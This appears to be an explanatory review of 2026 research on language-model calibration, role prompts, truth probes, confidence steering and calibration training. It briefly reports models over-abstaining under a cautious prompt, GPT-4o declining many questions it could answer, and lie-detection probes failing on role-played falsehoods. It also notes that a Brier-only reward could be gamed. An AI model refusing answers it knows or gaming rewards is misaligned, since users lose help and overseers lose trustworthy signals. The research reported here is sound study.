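Weighing experimental evidence is closer to a scientist's work than predicting the weather is. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested how a model weighs such evidence, using hypotheses from three areas of biology: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. The model read up to 16 earlier results of varying relevance, then estimated the probability that an experiment it hadn't seen would support the hypothesis. Exactly half of the hypotheses were supported.

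The table gives averages over the three areas. The calibration error is a version of expected calibration error (ECE) that doesn't sort forecasts into bins.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |

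GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were so poorly calibrated that always answering 50% would have given a better Brier score. Their main error was considerably underestimating how often the experiments would support the hypotheses.

A cautious role could push the models' probabilities, which were already too low, even lower. A model might take "cautious" to mean doubting any claim without strong support, which would have this effect, or staying near 50% when the evidence is thin, which would have helped here. The models' skepticism may be reasonable outside the test, since most drugs probably leave most genes largely unchanged. But the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half were supported, and the models could not know this from the standard prompt. Telling them to start from a probability of 50% modestly improved calibration but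 worsened discrimination.

Every prompt gave the model a role, "a scientific reasoning assistant" in two areas and "an expert geneticist and epidemiologist" in the third. Igoe and colleagues never varied these roles, so their results can't show whether the roles helped, only that they weren't enough to produce good probabilities.

### What training on a scoring rule added

The researchers trained Qwen3 by rewarding it according to the Brier score of each probability it stated. This reduced the calibration error by about 90% and raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77. The higher AUROC shows that training did more than shift every probability upwards. A version that produced a number directly, without writing it as text, reached an AUROC of 0.82 and a Brier score of 0.177.

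Recalibrating GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 with known outcomes from each area produced much of the same improvement in calibration. Their Brier scores fell to 0.206 and 0.200, while AUROC hardly changed. A scientist working on a new kind of question may have no such outcomes.

The benefits of training also depended on the subject area. When the researchers trained the version with direct numerical output on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 58% to 86% of the improvement in reliability, the part of the Brier score that measures calibration. It kept essentially none of the improvement in resolution, which measures how well the forecasts separate supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. The model had learned a suitable scale for its probabilities but not how to judge evidence in an unfamiliar area. The scale may have carried over only because half of the hypotheses in every area were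 supported.

A careful scientist should also change their mind by the right amount after a new result. Igoe and colleagues measured this by comparing each change in a model's stated odds with the change that the outcomes justified. Every model overreacted on average. Without training or written reasoning, Qwen3's changes in log odds were about eight times too large, but after training they were only slightly too large. In models that write their probabilities, part of the measured overreaction comes from random variation between replies, so the true overreaction is probably smaller.

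In a final test, the models chose which experiment to look at next. The prompt began "You are an expert scientist" and asked for the experiment whose result would most change the model's belief. Uncertainty was measured in bits, with a 50–50 question containing one bit. The first experiment removed 0.023 bits when chosen at random and at most 0.062 when chosen by a prompted model. The trained Qwen3 did no better than the others when prompted this way. The researchers then used trained models to simulate possible results for each experiment and calculated the expected reduction in uncertainty from each. Choosing the experiment with the largest expected reduction removed 0.155 bits.

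## Whether a role changes what the model represents as true

The experiments so far judged a role by what the model wrote. A role might change the model's answers by changing what it represents as true, or the model might represent the same facts as before and write what the character would say. In the second case, a cautious role can't make what the model represents as true more accurate, though it might still change how well the model expresses its uncertainty.

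*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines the internals of models playing people with outdated beliefs. Its opening example is Aristotle denying that the Earth orbits the Sun. The main experiment used fifteen characters: ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist.

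### Truth probes and outdated beliefs

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to separate true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements, recorded its activations at the end of each, and fitted a weight to every number so that the weighted sum was high for true statements and low for false ones. They could then use this sum to score new statements. For most comparisons they rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

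For each character, another model wrote 120 claims that are false by modern standards but that the character probably believed, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the scores of his beliefs should rise relative to those of the other false claims.

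The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- A system prompt gave the character's identity, period, style of speech and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed before the test, hinted at the character without naming it.
- Further training used 300 answers in character, written by another model.
- Open Character Training, a more thorough method, taught the model to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.
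- Training on bad medical advice served as a comparison. It involves no character but, like the training on insecure code described earlier, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations.

Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character every time the researchers asked for its name, birthplace, period and occupation, but its probe scores changed little. The system prompt lowered the scores for every kind of statement, including true ones, and lowered them least for the character's false beliefs. This happened with all 15 characters, so the role had some effect, but the beliefs still scored close to other false claims. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the prompt produced a gap of only 0.033 between the character's false beliefs and other false claims, and the gap went in the expected direction for just 9 characters.

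Part of the trace may not depend on the particular character. When the researchers gave Llama a set of 32 biographical facts about the other fourteen characters, the gap was still about three quarters as large as with facts about the right character.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested the models' behavior. They put one of the false claims into the model's own previous reply, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from that claim. The table shows the results for Llama under the three kinds of training.

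| Training | Change in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers usually abandoned the character's false beliefs, often while still talking like the character. It defended 65% of the claims that both the character and modern science accept, so it wasn't just giving way to pressure. Open Character Training had a deeper effect. It also made Llama 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern facts that the character could not have known.

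The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The 0.12 is a change relative to the matched false claims, and it was 0.20 at a deeper layer. The model trained on medical advice was tested on different claims, and its change of 0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible. Still, in both the probe and the behavioral tests, training a model to answer in character changed much less than the other two kinds of training did.

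### What a probe might miss

A probe finds whatever pattern best separates its training statements, which may not be truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. They also trained it on plain text but used it to score statements in a chat format. It still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 at the deeper layer used for the main comparison on Llama, but it did no better than chance at some middle layers.

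*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier lie-detection methods on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed to flag the resulting falsehoods reliably, which the paper attributes to probes tracking properties that are merely correlated with truth. One such property might be the kind of speaker. In the experiments with invented agents, Joshi and colleagues found that probes for truthfulness worked better when the training data contained a group of consistently truthful agents.

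A long conversation can also change the reading far more than Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts did. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B with yes-or-no questions. At first, telling the model that it was "opposite day" and giving a few reversed answers swapped the scores of true and false answers. They then included such reversals in the probe's training so that these would no longer swap the scores, and replayed a conversation in which an assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The scores for questions on that topic reversed again, while those for basic science stayed roughly the same.

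Gemma hadn't written that conversation, but a conversation about consciousness that it did take part in had a similar effect. A science fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect. The finding that role-play is shallow may therefore apply to a short prompt followed by a single statement, but not to a role the model has kept up over many turns. It is also possible that the probe in the chakra experiment had started to track what the assistant would say next. Sturgeon and colleagues' case is stronger because they also had behavioral evidence, although the link between probe scores and behavior was modest. The model defended about 7% of claims with a fairly low probe score and 27% of those with a fairly high one.

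### From Darwin to a cautious scientist

The Darwin role closely resembles the scientist in the illustrative prompt. Its system prompt describes a "careful, evidence-driven naturalist" who is modest, hedges when speculating and acknowledges uncertainty. But the researchers tested the role with short, unhedged statements and didn't measure the model's confidence or accuracy when playing it. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model expressed doubt more appropriately as Darwin than without a role.

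The behavioral test is also harder to interpret when the model plays a modest naturalist, because such a character may back down when told that many experts disagree. If so, backing down is weaker evidence that the model never believed the claim.

More importantly, a cautious scientist need not believe anything false. A model playing Darwin has to say things that conflict with what it learned about modern science, but a model playing a careful present-day researcher can use everything it knows. The role hasn't failed if the model's representation of the facts stays the same. That result gives less reason to hope that the role will correct a misconception, but the role could still make the model express doubt where it is likely to be wrong. The argument from imitating careful speakers also allowed for this smaller benefit, which requires only that the model already has some signal of its own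 uncertainty and doesn't normally report it well.

### Confidence that affects whether a model answers

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found such a signal and showed that changing it changes what a model does. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In phase one, the model had to choose an answer. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability it gave that answer, adjusted using separate questions so that confidence matched accuracy. They also showed the model its answer in a new request and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In phase two, the model saw the same questions with an extra option to abstain. The researchers falsely warned it that some questions might have no correct answer and added, "It's better to be safe than sorry."

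GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence from phase one predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Although GPT-4o used its confidence to decide which questions to answer, it decided poorly. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything and only 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If its answers would mostly have stayed the same, it had previously got about 340 of the 566 questions it declined right.

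Phase three tested whether changing a model's confidence changes how often it abstains. This required access to the model's activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions that Gemma had answered correctly, averaged its activations on each set, and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. They then used activation steering: adding this difference to the activations on new questions should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered strongly towards low confidence, and 7.0% when steered strongly towards high confidence.

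This is good evidence that something in those activations controls abstention. It is less clear that this is confidence, because the researchers selected the 50 examples by comparing the probability of the best answer with the probability of abstaining, so the difference may partly encode a readiness to abstain. In their statistical analysis, about two thirds of the effect came from a shift in probability from abstaining to answering, and a quarter from a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. Steering changed accuracy only slightly. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right when it answered a third of the questions, and 53.7% when it answered nearly all of them.

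In phase four, which resembles ordinary prompting, the researchers told the models to answer only above a stated level of confidence, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its original confidence still predicted which questions it would decline. But it was too strict, abstaining half the time on questions where its confidence was 80% when the threshold was only about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the instruction until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that worked. Small changes in a prompt's wording can therefore determine whether a model acts on its confidence at all.

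This fits the earlier results on cautious instructions, which mostly changed how readily models declined to answer and didn't improve their choice of which questions to decline. A better prompt could in principle still help by bringing the confidence models state in words closer to the confidence computed from their probabilities, which was better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A classifier that read Gemma's activations just before it answered could partly predict both kinds of confidence, which suggests that each captures only part of a richer internal signal. But the same activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of just 0.59, no better than the 0.62 for confidence based on probabilities. Even a role that made Gemma report everything this classifier could find would have given users only a weak warning of errors on these questions. Other models' activations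 may predict errors better.

### Internal directions for occupations

A role prompt changes a model's activations in a consistent way. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026), Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answer the same questions with and without an occupational role, then compared each model's activations. The average difference is a role vector, a direction in which the role moves the activations. The six roles included a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law, a general professor and a cashier.

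The researchers extracted each vector 30 times from separate sets of answers, and the results closely agreed. Even the mergers lawyer and the law professor, who know much the same things, had clearly different vectors. The change in activations was small, though, about a tenth the size of a typical activation. Much of it lay in a direction shared by all six roles, which may reflect a general effect of playing any role.

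Adding the vector without a role prompt could also make Qwen play the role. A judge found that Qwen expressed the intended role fully and coherently in 9.3% of answers without steering and 32.0% with it, which was close to the result with a role prompt. On Llama, the vectors were just as stable but had little effect on the answers, so a role can be clearly visible in a model's activations and still be hard to control through them.

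These results concern how strongly a model expresses an occupation. The judge didn't score whether the answers were true, so a stable vector for "scientist" would not show that the role adds knowledge or better judgment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate false claims that a character would accept from those it would reject. The probe was 95% accurate, but its direction was almost completely unrelated to the truth probe's. The model seems to represent what a character would say separately from what is true.

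The occupational study also suggests that a scientist role may have less effect on questions outside science. When prompted with a role, Qwen fully expressed it in 80.0% of answers to questions from the role's field, but in only 25.6% of answers to other questions. The role also faded over 30-turn conversations, and steering did not reliably prevent this.

### Training on reactions to everyday events

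Training can change a model's caution even when the training material contains no factual questions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, started from a psychotherapy theory that people's beliefs about themselves shape how they react, what they notice and whether they keep trying. They trained versions of ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version on roughly 340 reactions that reflected one of six beliefs, such as being incapable or being capable.

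The researchers then gave three of these models the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, with "I don't know" as an added option. They had trained one of the models three times, so there were five comparisons. To rule out a difference in knowledge, they looked at questions that both the incapable and the capable version had answered correctly without the extra option. On these, the incapable version assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable version did. For Qwen3-8B, the probability was 20.3% in the incapable version and 3.6% in the capable one.

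Accuracy hardly changed. Without the extra option, the two versions differed by at most 2.2 percentage points on TruthfulQA, and on a separate set of 200 factual questions the incapable versions scored 0.5 to 4 points lower. Their stated confidence was also 0.7 to 2.3 points lower on a nine-point scale. But training a model to react as if it were worthless lowered stated confidence at least as much, so the drop seems to come from a negative outlook in general rather than from doubts about ability.

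The models' extra caution was also not specific to questions they couldn't answer. Across all 817 questions, the incapable version of Qwen3-8B gave "I don't know" 15.8 points more probability than the capable version did. On the questions both versions could answer, the difference was 16.7 points. In each of the other four comparisons, the two differences were also within about a point of each other. Because both versions were trained, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the incapable version becoming more hesitant and how much from the capable one becoming less so.

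Wu and colleagues then tried to produce the same effects with prompts. One prompt was a persona of 58 to 84 words describing someone with the belief. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more probability the incapable version gave to "I don't know" than the capable version did.

| Model | After training | With a written persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +6.8 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +15.8 | +0.7 |
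| Gemma-4-E4B | +11.9 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.8 | +8.3 |

Across four tasks and four models, prompting reproduced the effect of training in 14 of 16 cases, and both failures were in Qwen3-8B. This count is somewhat generous because it includes cases where only one of several prompts worked. The personas also described some of the person's habits directly, so they gave the model more explicit guidance than the reactions did.

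None of the personas was a scientist, and a scientist can be cautious without doubting their own competence. But a prompt that makes the scientist sound timid or inadequate could have a similar effect and lead a model to withhold answers it has learned.

### Rewarding an honest probability

Training can target confidence directly if the reward depends on whether the stated probability was justified. The model answers a question and states a probability c, and a program checks the answer and sets z to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score:

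reward = z − (c − z)²

If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward is q minus the expected Brier score worked out at the start, which leaves

expected reward = q² − (c − q)²

The expected reward is therefore highest when c equals q. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.36 when it states 60% confidence and 0.27 when it states 90%. The q² term also rewards the model for finding better answers. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence.

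The formula shows which statement gets the highest reward, but training may not find it. This kind of training makes a model more likely to repeat replies that received a high reward, so the model learns little about confidence values it rarely states. Before training, the three reasoning models that Wang and colleagues examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies, and they mostly stated high confidence even when their answers were wrong. The researchers proved that the pressure on each value is proportional to how often the model uses it, so if a model states 30% once in a thousand replies, even a large reward for doing so has little influence.

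This explains why the reward lowered one model's expected calibration error (ECE) during training without raising its AUROC. After training, that model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To solve this, Wang and colleagues taught the model to use a wider range of confidence values before the reward-based training. They had it answer each training question 50 times and gave each reply a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the reply's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 10 of the 50 replies were right, the success rate was 20%, so a right reply got a target of 60% and a wrong one got 10%. They used equal numbers of replies for each target value, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning only in the right replies.

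The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of math problems like those in its training and eight sets of other questions.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, math | AUROC, math | ECE, math | Accuracy, other | AUROC, other | ECE, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59% | 0.72 | 0.34 | 45% | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Reward only | 65% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Wider range first, then reward | 67% | 0.86 | 0.09 | 46% | 0.71 | 0.18 |

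The reward alone improved discrimination on these test sets, even though AUROC had stayed flat during training. Teaching a wider range first improved discrimination further without reducing accuracy. No role or cautious instruction in the earlier experiments improved both calibration and discrimination this much across so many kinds of question. Unlike prompting, the training had the advantage of using thousands of answers that a program had marked right or wrong.

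The benefits were smaller on questions outside math, where the fully trained model had an average Brier score of 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. The model trained with the reward alone scored 0.31. As with the models trained to predict biology experiments, the improvement in how the model scaled its confidence carried over to unfamiliar questions better than its ability to tell which answers were right.
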